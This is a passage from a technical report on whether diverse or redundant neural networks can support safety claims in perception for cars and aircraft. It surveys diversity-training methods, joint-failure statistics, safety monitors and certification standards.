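Liu and Yao described the best-known method, negative correlation learning, in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999). It trains all the networks together and rewards each one for differing from the group's average. For every training example, the procedure is:

1. Compute the average f̄ of all the networks' outputs.
2. For each network, with output f and correct answer t, compute (f − t) − λ(f − f̄).
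3. Adjust that network's weights to lower its output if the result is positive, or raise it if the result is negative.

The number λ sets the strength of the reward. At λ = 0, each network corrects its own error, as in separate training. At λ = 1, the expression reduces to f̄ − t, so every network corrects the error of the average.

If two networks estimate a distance of 20 metres as 18 and 24, training them separately would raise the first estimate and lower the second. At λ = 1, training lowers both because their average, 21, is too high, even though the first estimate is already too low. Training on this example would also stop at estimates of 0 and 40 metres, because their average is correct, but neither network would be useful as a backup. With λ below 1, training on one example stops only when both estimates are correct, but the pull towards the correct answer is weaker.

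*Regularized negative correlation learning for neural network ensembles* points out another drawback of λ = 1. The method then trains the whole group as one large network, with nothing to stop it from fitting random noise in the training data.

Brown and colleagues proved that, for a group of M networks, λ must stay below M/(M − 1), which is 2 for a pair and about 1.1 for ten. Above that limit, the loss has no minimum. In most of their experiments, the weights stayed stable up to about λ = 1 and diverged beyond it.

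The method worked well on some tasks. Brown and colleagues used it to train twelve small networks to predict a chemical property of drug compounds, and the mean squared error was 0.587, compared with 0.769 when they trained the networks separately. Two older methods that vary the training data did better at predicting house prices. The benefit also shrank as the networks became more complex, and even the most complex had only 12 hidden units. *Robust Regression via Deep Negative Correlation Learning* (2019) later applied the method to deep networks, again to estimate quantities.

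### Penalising a shared wrong answer

Gottschalk and colleagues tried a penalty designed for classifiers. When one network misclassifies a training image, the loss rises with the probability that the other network assigns to the same wrong answer. If the first classifies an "a" as an "o", and the second assigns "o" a probability of q, the penalty is −log(1 − q), which is about 0.1 for q = 0.1 and 2.3 for q = 0.9. The penalty also applies with the networks' roles swapped, and a weight sets its importance relative to the ordinary loss.

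The first experiment used pairs of networks trained on handwritten letters. Without the penalty, single networks classified just over 91% of the letters correctly on average, and adding the two networks' probabilities raised this to about 93.5%. The pair did best at a penalty weight of about 7.5, which lowered the error correlation to around 0.5. Its accuracy rose by almost one percentage point, while the single networks' average accuracy fell slightly. At a weight of 200, the correlation fell below 0.3, but the single networks' average accuracy fell to roughly 72%.

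By the joint failure formula, the heavily penalised pair is a worse safety system than the ordinary one, even though its errors are less correlated. In ordinary pairs trained on the same letters, both networks failed on about 6.5% of them. Two networks that are each wrong 28% of the time would both fail on 7.8% even if their errors were independent, and on about 14% if the correlation were 0.3.

Reducing the correlation from the usual 0.7 to 0.5 helps a safety argument only a little. If failures were rare, it would raise the maximum improvement over a single channel from about 1.4 times to 2 times.

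The penalty also had the least effect on confident errors, which a confidence check would not catch. In the most uncertain of Gottschalk and colleagues' eight groups of letters, the correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.07, but in the three most confident groups it stayed at 0.99 or higher. The penalty worked better at high confidence on CIFAR10, where the correlation fell from 1.0 to 0.89 in the most confident group and from 0.99 to 0.76 in the next.

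With five networks, a strong penalty ruined most of the group.

| Penalty weight | Mean error correlation | Accuracy of single networks | At least one right | At least three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 0.67 | 91% | 96% | 92% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 91% | 96% | 92% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 85% to 91% | 97% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.43 | 39% to 91% | 93% | 64% |

At a weight of 100, one network still read 91% of the letters correctly, while the other four fell to 73%, 60%, 51% and 39%. The best network's errors correlated only weakly with the others', but the weaker networks often misread the same letters. At a weight of 10, the share of letters that all five misread fell from about 4% to 3%. That helps a system that needs only one correct channel, but a system that needed three would have done worse.

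Gottschalk and colleagues also tried penalising the correlation between the networks' errors directly. This produced negative correlations but improved the group even less. When each of the five networks saw a digit from a different angle, the penalty did not help. A penalty weight of 10 lowered the mean correlation only from 0.25 to 0.22, and the share of digits that at least one network read correctly fell from 97% to 96%.

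### Why large networks can get worse

The letter classifiers were small. The broadest evidence on larger networks comes from *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), in which Abe, Buchanan and colleagues trained 574 ensembles, most with four members, on four sets of images. They used four training terms, each of which could either reward or penalise disagreement between members.

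| Training | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding disagreement | 73% of 86 ensembles improved | 61% of 134 ensembles got worse, 29% showed no significant change |
| Penalising disagreement | 56% of 82 ensembles got worse | 74% of 149 ensembles did as well or better |

"Large" here includes ResNet-18, which is fairly small by current standards. On the full ImageNet dataset, three ResNet-18s trained in the ordinary way had a combined accuracy of 71.5%. Training them with a moderate reward for disagreement lowered this to 71.1%, and a strong reward lowered it to 70.2%.

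Abe and colleagues attribute the damage to the fact that most of a large network's answers are both confident and correct. If four networks each give the right answer a probability of 99%, they can disagree substantially only if at least one of them becomes less sure of it. To make networks disagree only where they were about to be wrong, a training method would need advance information about where the errors were. To test this explanation, they looked at the test images on which the reward had increased disagreement most, and found that an ordinary ensemble would have classified most of them correctly.

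Small networks give more wrong or uncertain answers, so disagreement can help more often. If this explanation is right, large networks that estimate quantities should also be able to benefit from disagreement, because one network's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues confirmed this.

Abe and colleagues measured the quality of the averaged prediction, which limits what their result means for redundant channels. In Gottschalk and colleagues' five-network test with a penalty weight of 10, the combined answer was 92% accurate, the same as with separate training, but all five networks failed together less often. A gain like this would not show up in Abe and colleagues' accuracy figures. Their explanation still matters for safety, because a channel that becomes less confident about pedestrians it used to detect will miss more of them.

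### Choosing networks instead of changing them

Developers can avoid damaging the networks by training more of them than they need and keeping a good combination. They run every candidate on the same labelled images, record the failures, and compare the combinations. *Diversity in Machine Learning* (2018) describes a version called GASEN, which uses a genetic algorithm (repeated rounds of random variation and selection) to weight each network. GASEN is based on the principle that combining many of the available networks may work better than combining all of them.

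Deciding what to select for is the difficult part. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, tested all 364 possible groups of three from 14 ImageNet classifiers. They measured disagreement between two networks as the share of images on which exactly one was right. Groups with more disagreement tended to gain less over their best member. Under majority voting, most groups did worse than their best member.

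Much of this pattern probably comes from weak networks, which disagree with strong ones by making more errors, as Doran and Reif's fully connected network did. A developer who wants a backup should therefore directly count how often the networks fail together.

In more than a thousand ensembles of separately trained networks, Abe and colleagues also found that the members' quality mattered more than their diversity. When members were equally good on average, ensembles with mixed architectures did slightly better than those with a single architecture. But choosing stronger networks improved the results far more, even though the strongest ones gave very similar answers.

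Choosing the pair with the fewest joint failures also makes its test result look too good. Fourteen networks form 91 pairs. Suppose each pair averages 10 joint failures in a test of a given size. If the counts varied independently around that average, the lowest of the 91 counts would probably be four or fewer. A developer who picked that pair and reported its count would understate the joint failure rate by more than half, so the chosen pair needs another test on images not used to choose it.

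### Separating adversarial weaknesses

Another group of methods aims to stop an altered image that fools one network from fooling the rest.

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, had already argued that making accurate networks differ in their errors would cost too much accuracy. Their method, ADP, leaves the networks free to agree on the right answer and separates only the probabilities they give to wrong ones. For each training image, it removes the probability of the correct class from every network's output and scales the remaining list of numbers to length one. For two networks, the diversity score is then:

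1 − (cosine of the angle between the two lists)²

The score is 0 if both networks divide the remaining probability among the wrong answers in the same proportions. It is 1 if, for a 50 km/h sign, one network puts all its remaining probability on 30 and the other puts all of its on 80. When the score is high, an attack that pushes both networks away from the right answer should tend to produce two different wrong answers, which a comparison can detect. Pang and colleagues add a second term that keeps the combined output from becoming completely certain, because otherwise training would leave no probability on the wrong answers to separate.

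ADP cannot help with a plain yes-or-no question, such as whether a pedestrian is present, because there is only one wrong answer.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, try to give each network different weaknesses. Their method builds on Ilyas and colleagues' idea of fragile features and starts from networks that have already had ordinary training. Suppose there are three, and the training batch contains a dog and a cat. The procedure is:

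1. Alter the dog picture slightly, until one layer of the first network responds to it almost as it does to the cat. A person still sees a dog.
2. Train the second and third networks to call the altered picture a dog.
3. Do the same for the weaknesses of the second and third networks, updating every network in turn.

Each network learns to resist the inputs that fool the others, but not the ones that fool it. With three small classifiers on CIFAR10, only 3% to 6% of the adversarial inputs that fooled one network also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for networks trained with ADP. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed about the same. An attacker who could inspect the whole ensemble could still fool it fairly easily. Yang and colleagues expected this, because the method gives the networks different weaknesses rather than removing them.

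*TRS* (2021) works with gradients. The gradient of a network's loss at an image is the direction of pixel changes that increases its error fastest. If two networks' gradients are at right angles, a tiny change in the worst direction for one has almost no effect on the other. But a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of an image, and a slightly larger change may reach a region where the gradients are similar. *TRS* therefore also penalises steep gradients nearby, which keeps each network's behaviour smoother. For gradients g₁ and g₂, the added loss is:

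a × |cosine of the angle between g₁ and g₂| + b × (largest combined length of g₁ and g₂ near the image)

The numbers a and b are weights. The absolute value prevents training from making the gradients point in opposite directions, in which case a change that helped one network would harm the other.

The table shows how many CIFAR10 images the ensembles in the *TRS* experiments still classified correctly under a strong attack with full access to the networks. The columns give the largest change allowed to a pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

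| Training method | Change up to 0.01 | Change up to 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| DVERGE | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Gradients at right angles, no smoothing | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| *TRS* | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The third row confirms that separating the gradients does not help by itself. Against a simpler, one-step attack with a change of 0.02, DVERGE got 63.8% correct, compared with 44.2% for TRS, so neither method is best in every case.

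Yang and colleagues measured transfer on 1,000 images that all the networks had classified correctly before the attack, and *TRS* defines transfer with the same condition. Neither measure would therefore count a pedestrian whom both networks miss in normal use.

### Disagreeing on images without labels

More than one rule often fits the labels in a training set. If every labelled bicycle has a rider, a network can label the training images correctly by detecting riders or by detecting wheels and a frame. Networks tend to learn whichever rule is simpler, so two networks trained separately may well learn the same one.

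Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, look for the other rules with a method called D-BAT. It needs labelled images and a set of unfamiliar images that nobody has labelled. For a yes-or-no question:

1. Train the first network on the labelled images in the ordinary way.
2. Train the second network on the same labelled images, with an added penalty for agreeing with the first on the unlabelled ones.

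If p and q are the probabilities that the two networks give to "yes" on an unlabelled image, the penalty is:

−log( p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q )

The bracketed expression is the chance that two answers drawn separately with these probabilities would differ. If the first network gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 1.7 when the second also gives 0.9 and about 0.2 when the second gives 0.1. Pagliardini and colleagues tried training both networks at once but found this unstable.

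Suppose the unlabelled images include bicycles lying in the road. The first network relies on riders to detect bicycles, so it outputs "no bicycle". If the second learns to detect wheels, it can output "bicycle" and avoid the penalty while still fitting the labelled images. The two networks would then no longer share the blind spot.

D-BAT also has a theoretical justification. If some rule is right on both the labelled and the unfamiliar images, the first network's error on the unfamiliar images is at most its disagreement there with the most different network that still fits the labels. D-BAT tries to find such a network, so the pair's disagreement roughly indicates how wrong the first network might be. Pagliardini and colleagues report that the method reduced reliance on accidental cues and improved uncertainty estimates on several datasets.

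Lee and colleagues developed a closely related method, DivDis, in parallel. According to Pagliardini and colleagues, it minimises the mutual information between networks on the unlabelled images, meaning how well one network's answer predicts the other's. Low mutual information between answers is different from independence between failures. Two perfect networks would always give the same answers, so each network's answers would fully predict the other's.

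D-BAT has the same difficulty in a stronger form. When two networks disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is wrong, so if they disagreed on every unlabelled image, their error rates on those images would add up to 100%. That might be acceptable for images with bicycles lying in the road, but most of a car's recordings show ordinary streets where the first network is correct. On an empty street, the second network could disagree only by reporting a bicycle that is not there. To avoid many such false alarms, developers need to keep the penalty weak or limit it to images on which the first network's answer is in doubt.

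### Will the diversity hold on inputs nobody foresaw?

A training method can keep two networks from making the same errors on any image its developers have, but the networks may still respond the same way to something missing from those images, such as a mattress on the motorway. This is the most serious objection to enforced diversity, because developers can fix known failures in other ways. For example, after Feldman and colleagues discovered that flashing lights disturbed detectors, developers could add such lights to the training images.

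This objection applies most directly to penalties that depend on errors in the training set. Late in training, a large network may make almost no errors on its training images. Gottschalk and colleagues' penalty applies only when one of the networks is wrong, so if that happened on 1 training image in 10,000, the other 9,999 would add nothing to the penalty. Whether the two networks differed on unfamiliar images would then depend on what they happened to learn from very few examples.

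Rosales and colleagues trained groups of three ResNet-50s on ImageNet with a form of negative correlation learning, which rewards networks for making different predictions. They then tested the groups on four kinds of image damage that had not appeared in training, including simulated water drops and lines across the picture. The reward did not make the groups more resistant to the damage, and stronger rewards stopped the networks from learning.

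Training on a mixture of the group's loss and the members' own losses did help on three of the four kinds of damage. Unlike the other method, it does not explicitly reward disagreement. Rosales and colleagues also compared the penalised networks with three separately trained networks of different architectures. The separately trained networks gave more varied answers on all six test sets, both when the group was right and when it was wrong. On this evidence, using different architectures varies the answers more than penalising three copies of the same one, although varied answers do not guarantee fewer joint failures.

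Abe and colleagues repeated their accuracy tests on CIFAR10.1, a newer collection of images of the same kinds of object. Rewarding disagreement again helped small networks and harmed large ones. This is only a mild change of conditions, though, so the result provides little evidence about snow or fallen cargo.

The objection applies less to methods that use unlabelled images. A fleet of cars can record far more video than anybody could label, and some of it will contain situations that no engineer has thought of. D-BAT does not require anyone to find those situations first. If the recordings had included emergency vehicles at night, D-BAT could have trained two detectors to disagree on that footage before anybody knew that the lights were a problem.

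But the method can use only what the cars have recorded, and the second network may learn to disagree in an unhelpful way. Suppose the labelled images come from an old camera and the unlabelled ones from a new camera with slightly different colours. The second network could learn to recognise the new camera's images and reverse its answers on them, while using the same rule as the first network on everything else. The networks would disagree strongly during training, but both would still miss a bicycle lying in the road whenever the old camera filmed it. Drawing both sets from the same cameras and streets removes this shortcut, but it also makes the unlabelled images more like the labelled ones.

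Developers could test whether the networks still make different errors on unfamiliar inputs by keeping one kind of input, such as emergency lights at night, out of the labelled images, the unlabelled images and the data used to select the networks. They would then count how often both networks miss the same vehicle under those lights, and compare this with the count for an equally accurate pair trained in the ordinary way. Repeating the test with other kinds of input would show how general the effect is.

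## How much safety credit a redundant learned system can claim

A safety case is the documented argument and evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. For a system with two perception channels, it depends on the joint failure rate the developers can defend. According to premise 5, feasible testing can establish that rate, and much less testing would be needed if the channels failed independently.

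### What independence would save

Gottschalk and colleagues estimated the savings for German roads. They start from a 2019 figure of one death per 250 million kilometres of human driving. In their most favourable case, an automated car has to be ten times safer, perception errors may account for up to half of the remaining risk, and testers label one camera frame for every 10 metres driven. Perception must then make a fatal error on no more than 1 frame in 500 billion. Showing this directly, with 95% confidence, takes 1.5 trillion labelled frames without a fatal error.

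If two channels failed independently, the pair would meet the target even if each failed on about 1 frame in 700,000. The costs in the table are based on a labelling cost of 0.775 euros a frame, Gottschalk and colleagues' lowest estimate.

| What testers assume about the two channels | Frames to label | Cost in euros |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (they test the whole system) | 1.5 trillion | 1.16 trillion |
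| Error correlation of 0.01 | 36.9 billion | 29 billion |
| Independent failures | 52.2 million | 40 million |

The first cost is about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019, while a large carmaker could afford the last. The figure in the last row may even be too high, because Gottschalk and colleagues calculated the savings from failures per kilometre but applied them to frames. Using frames throughout gives about 5.2 million.

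### Proving independence takes as long as testing the system

To use the last row, developers have to show that the correlation is no larger than about p, the failure rate of one channel. An estimate of the correlation from N frames has a typical error of about 1/√N, so getting that error below p takes about 1/p² frames. At 95% confidence, Gottschalk and colleagues get about 2.7/p² frames, compared with 3/p² for testing the whole system directly for a joint failure rate of p², which is the test the developers wanted to avoid.

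The formula assumes that the estimated correlation follows a bell curve, which is doubtful for rare yes-or-no events. Suppose each channel fails on 1 frame in 10,000. The formula then requires 270 million frames, but two independent channels would fail together on only 2.7 of those frames on average, and a bell curve is a poor approximation for such small counts.

Counting joint failures directly avoids the approximation. If testers see none in 300 million frames, they can be 95% confident that the joint rate is at most 1 in 100 million. But two independent channels have exactly that joint rate, so they would pass this test only 5% of the time. A fairer test would check that the joint rate is at most twice the independent rate, which is equivalent to a correlation below 0.0001. That takes about 600 million frames. Independent channels would fail together about six times in that many frames,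 and six observed failures give a 95% upper limit of 11.8 on the expected number, just below the 12 expected at twice the independent rate. The approximation is therefore too optimistic by a factor of about two, which doesn't change the conclusion.

Butler and Finelli of NASA had reached the same conclusion about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991). They imagined three versions of a program that run once a second and vote, each failing on one run in a million. If the failures are independent, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, they wrote, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

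A long test with no joint failures can also be weak evidence of independence. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would expect about 3 system failures in 10 billion hours, but the true rate is over 300 times higher.

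Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can refute independence in systems that fail fairly often but can never confirm it in systems that hardly ever fail. The one possible solution they saw was to find a formula for the system's failure rate that uses only quantities measurable with moderate testing.

### Joint failure rates that testers can measure

Less ambitious claims are feasible. The table again assumes that each channel fails on 1 frame in 10,000 and that there is one labelled frame every 10 metres.

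| Claimed joint failure rate | Improvement over one channel | Frames without a joint failure, for 95% confidence | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10-fold | 300,000 | 3,000 km |
| 1 in a million | 100-fold | 3 million | 30,000 km |
| 1 in 100 million | 10,000-fold | 300 million | 3 million km |

Labelling the frames in the second row would cost about 2.3 million euros at the lowest price. This kind of claim doesn't depend on a theory of why the channels differ, and it covers every cause of joint failure that occurs in the test as often as it normally does. It doesn't cover a change of country, season or camera. A single joint failure in the test also raises the required number of frames by more than half.

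It also does not hold after retraining. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, retrained a network that sorts computer network traffic into harmless sessions and attacks. Its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 sessions that it had previously classified correctly. Since 1% of the test set is about 1,700 sessions, nearly half of the remaining errors were new.

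Bloomfield and colleagues point out that retraining one channel can give a pair of channels a new joint failure, even if that channel improves on average. For example, a camera network may happen to be right in a situation where the lidar fails, and retraining may make it wrong there. They advise developers not to assume independence and to base any figure for failure correlation on experiments where possible.

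### Assuming a share of common failures

Safety engineers who cannot measure the joint failure rate often assume one, using the beta factor. Beta (β) is the share of a channel's failures that hit all the channels at once. If the remaining failures are independent, then for two channels that each fail at rate p:

joint failure rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p is 1 in 10,000 and β is 5%, the joint failure rate is about 5 in a million, which is 20 times lower than one channel's. The first term accounts for nearly all of that rate. When failures are rare, β therefore has the same effect as the error correlation ρ, and the pair can be at most about 1/β times better than one channel.

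The international standard for safety-related electronics, IEC 61508, includes a scoring method for β. Engineers award points for measures such as physical separation and different technologies, and the total determines β, which ranges from 0.5% to 5% for electronic logic and from 1% to 10% for sensors. The method is meant for hardware failures. Engineers cannot tell from separate cables and power supplies whether two networks have both learned to ignore a bicycle without a rider. Researchers have measured error correlations between image networks, mostly between 0.2 and 0.7. These do not support a β of 5%, although those networks fail far more often than a safe channel could.

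A developer can replace the assumption with a measurement by collecting known failures of the first channel and running the second channel on the same inputs. If the second channel is right on all 300 of 300 such inputs, β is at most 1% with 95% confidence. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, finding 300 failures takes about 3 million labelled frames, the same number as in the middle row of the last table. The method therefore saves no labelling, and nearly all of the effort goes into finding the first channel's failures.

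### Worst-case limits

Another approach is to look for the highest joint failure rate compatible with what the developers know. Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, start from Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which an input of difficulty θ defeats two versions from the same process with probability θ². If no input is more difficult than some highest value θ_max, then θ² is never more than θ_max × θ. Averaging over all inputs gives:

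expected joint failure rate ≤ θ_max × (average failure rate of one version)

If no input defeats more than a tenth of the versions that a process could produce, adding a second version makes the system at least ten times less likely to fail on average, whatever the mix of inputs. Also knowing the smallest fraction of versions that any input defeats gives a tighter bound.

Bishop and Strigini estimated difficulty for an industrial plant's shutdown system from the size of the logic that each kind of emergency uses and the density of faults in similar equipment. Their values ranged from 0.0045 to 0.0378. If each channel fails on 1 demand in 100, both fail on at most 3.8 demands in 10,000 when only the highest difficulty is known, and on at most 2.5 in 10,000 when the lowest is known too. If the channels failed independently, both would fail on 1 in 10,000. So even at the higher limit, the second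 channel would cut failures at least 26-fold. But Bishop and Strigini assumed that larger pieces of logic contain proportionally more faults, and they call their method preliminary. The limit is also an average over possible pairs, and a flaw in a shared specification would invalidate it.

Practically every ImageNet classifier that Meding and colleagues tested failed on the "impossible" images, which puts the highest difficulty for neural networks, θ_max, at about 1. The limit then guarantees no improvement. A developer could account for such inputs separately. If at most 1 input in 100,000 has a difficulty above 0.1, and each channel fails on 1 input in 10,000, the expected joint failure rate is at most 2 in 100,000: 1 in 100,000 from the hard inputs and 1 in 100,000 from the rest. That is at least a 5-fold improvement over a single channel. However, showing that hard inputs are this rare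 takes about 300,000 test inputs, as many as it takes to show a joint failure rate of 1 in 100,000 by counting joint failures.

### A second channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found the kind of formula Butler and Finelli had hoped for. It applies to a pair in which channel A is complex and certain to fail occasionally, while channel B does so little and has been analysed so thoroughly that it may contain no dangerous fault. They call a channel like B "possibly perfect", where "perfect" means that it would never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it ran.

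Their model was the Sizewell B reactor. Its primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it is free of faults. The secondary system is much simpler and hard-wired, and either one can shut the reactor down. For a pair like this:

probability that the system fails on an input ≤ p_A × p_B

Here p_A is the probability that A fails on the input, and p_B is the probability that B is not perfect. The reasoning has three steps:

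1. The system fails only if A and B both fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect.
2. To be on the safe side, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is perfect does not vary from one input to the next. The news that A has failed on this input therefore doesn't change the probability that B is imperfect, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

Two fallible channels don't allow the third step, because both tend to fail on difficult inputs.

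Assessors don't know p_A and p_B exactly, and a discovery about one channel can shake their confidence in both. If A fails because its designers misunderstood what the plant needs, B's designers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby collect all such shared doubts in a separate probability C, and pessimistically assume that if a shared fault exists, the system always fails:

probability of failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

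P_A and P_B are now the assessors' best estimates. With C at 1 in 100,000, P_A at 1 in 1,000 and P_B at 1 in 100, the result is about 2 in 100,000. Testing supports the value of P_A, and this takes about 3,000 failure-free trials at 95% confidence. Showing the final figure directly would take about 150,000 such trials.

The claim's weak point is the basis for the other two numbers, P_B and C. P_B depends on how strongly assessors believe in a proof and an analysis, and Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience in setting it. C also limits the benefit of improving the channels. British nuclear regulators recommend that assessors never claim less than 1 in 100,000 for common causes. With C at that value, if P_A and P_B both fell to 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the claim would stay at about 1 in 100,000.

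*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) shows how to combine the two estimates without assuming that the assessors' doubts about them are independent. Assessors multiply the two upper bounds and add their doubts about each. If they are 95% sure that p_A is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% sure that p_B is, they can be at least 85% sure that the system fails on fewer than 1 input in 100 million. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

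A flight in February 2005 shows why C matters. An Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London when two of its engines stopped because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. As Littlewood and Rushby recount, two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft used whichever was judged healthier. The one judged healthier could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate, simpler device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. The same mistaken idea of what counts as healthy had disabled the main channel and caused the simple one to be ignored.

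### What a simple channel could check in perception

No trained detector is a candidate for channel B. A claim of perfection needs a precise statement of what the channel must do, and nobody can write one for "report every pedestrian" in terms of pixels. A simple channel would have to do without recognising anything. A car could use distance measurements to check whether something solid lies ahead within its stopping distance. At speed v, with reaction time t and braking deceleration a, the rule is to brake if the nearest obstacle in the car's path is closer than:

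v × t + v²/2a

At 50 km/h, with half a second to react and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 23 metres. A rule based on this distance takes a few lines of code, and engineers could prove that the code follows it. In an aircraft on the ground, a similar check could compare the sign a network has read with the signs the airport map shows near the aircraft's position.

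But Littlewood and Rushby's definition covers the whole channel, including its sensor. If a lidar ever misses an obstacle it should have reported, the channel is imperfect, p_B is 1, and the inequality implies only that the pair is no worse than channel A. Bloomfield and colleagues met this problem with a self-driving golf cart, whose lidar acted as a safety monitor for the camera's blind spot. In laboratory tests, the lidar failed to detect some obstacles there or measured their distance poorly, and neither problem had appeared in simulation.

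Developers can still claim near-perfection for a simple channel's rule and code, as long as they treat its sensor separately. The sensor's misses will tend to occur in the same rain or snow that impairs the main channel, so someone has to measure how often both fail together. A simple channel has no learned blind spots, but its sensor still contributes to the joint failure rate. The channel also cannot check the colour of a traffic light, and it adds its own false alarms to those of the main channel.

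### A monitor that helped less as the network improved

Many safety arguments combine two measured figures, the rate at which the main channel creates dangerous situations and the share of those situations that a monitor resolves (its coverage). In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested whether coverage stays the same when the main channel learns.

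In the CARLA simulator, a neural network drove the car directly from its sensor data, and a separate monitor with no learned parts used lidar to track obstacles and brake in an emergency. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios, usually until it crashed. They then replayed every crash with the monitor able to brake during the last two seconds. The table compares the second and fifth versions, with results averaged over four levels of traffic.

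| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 58% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.154 | 0.174 |

The car as a whole was safer with the second version, even though the fifth drove better. Training had mostly removed the kinds of crash that the monitor could have prevented. An engineer who measured the monitor's coverage with the second version and assumed it was the same with the fifth would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39% below the actual rate.

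These cars crashed every few kilometres, and Terrosi and colleagues offer the result only as proof that the effect can occur. The result is consistent with the difficulty function, under which removing the easy failures leaves the channels sharing a larger fraction of those that remain. The test also made the monitor look better than it should have, because false alarms could not cause accidents. The monitor raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of the cases where no braking was necessary. If each case was one simulation step, at ten steps a second, the monitor would have called for needless braking two to six times a minute.

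This experiment is consistent with Littlewood and Rushby's inequality, which already assumes that an imperfect monitor fails whenever the main channel does. Under that assumption, developers could have claimed no safety credit for this monitor, even though it prevented more than half of the crashes. To claim that credit, they have to test the network and the monitor together and repeat the test after each round of training.

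### What standards and regulators accept

Standards give little numerical credit for dissimilar software. According to Ashmore and colleagues, the aviation software standard DO-178C says that the degree of dissimilarity is usually not measurable, and that work done before the versions diverge can put the same error into all of them. In conventional programs this shared work is mainly the requirements, while in networks it would include labelling rules, shared recordings and a common pretrained backbone.

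Other safety authorities are similarly cautious. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance says that software versions written from the same requirements may not fail independently. A common position of nuclear regulators from several countries acknowledges that choosing how to make software diverse rests on engineering judgement, and calls better scientific support an open research question. IEC 61508 requires an analysis of common causes of failure and says that no algorithm for combining protective techniques suits every application. A US military airworthiness handbook does set a number for common-mode failure, a probability of 1 in a billion, but engineers verify it by analysing fault trees and hazards, and no test could confirm a probability that low.

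None of these documents was written with neural networks in mind. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) found no published standard specifically for certifying machine learning. The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, covers electronic malfunctions. A newer one, ISO/PAS 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a detector works as trained and still misses someone, but it set no strict criteria for learned components.

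Regulators and standards bodies have since started to fill the gap:

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency on machine learning | First issue in 2021, extended in March 2024 |
| EASA rulemaking | Proposed requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation | Consultation opened in November 2025 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Joint US and European process standard for machine learning in aviation | Still a draft in 2025 |
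| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Published in December 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products, including cars without drivers | First edition in 2020, third in 2023 |

UL 4600 is built around the safety case, so a developer who relies on redundancy has to argue for it and supply evidence. That evidence can include a measured joint failure rate.

### Two networks for reading runway signs

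In 2023 Konstantin Dmitriev and colleagues proposed a way to get certification credit from two dissimilar neural networks under existing aviation rules. Their example system uses camera images to find and read signs beside runways and taxiways. Aviation rules assign software a design assurance level from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety. The researchers had earlier shown how a system with a single network could meet level D, and they used two dissimilar networks to reach level C.

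The step relies on a rule in aviation's guidelines for developing aircraft systems, which in some arrangements allows two independent components to be built to one level lower than a single component would need. But the guidelines define independence by how engineers specified and developed the components, which corresponds to the first two premises of the argument for unlike channels. The rule doesn't require anyone to show premise 3, that the components fail independently.

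Aviation standards don't assign failure rates to software levels, but a rough calculation shows how much correlated errors matter. Safety assessments commonly allow a minor failure (associated with level D) about once in 1,000 flight hours and a major failure (level C) about once in 100,000. Suppose each network misreads 1 sign in 1,000, and both may misread the same sign no more than once in 100,000 signs. By the joint failure formula, the correlation between their errors must then be below about 0.009. At a correlation of 0.2, roughly the lowest for any pair of detectors in Nagao and Machida's simulator, both networks would fail on about 1 sign in 5,000, which is 20 times the allowed rate.

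The closest experiment is also evidence against independence. Gao and colleagues combined three traffic-sign networks by majority vote, and the vote was wrong about seven times as often as it would have been if the networks had failed independently.

These figures leave out the protection gained by comparing the two networks' outputs. If the networks give different readings, the system can withhold its answer and leave the reading to the pilots, so an error goes undetected only when both networks give the same wrong reading or both miss the sign.

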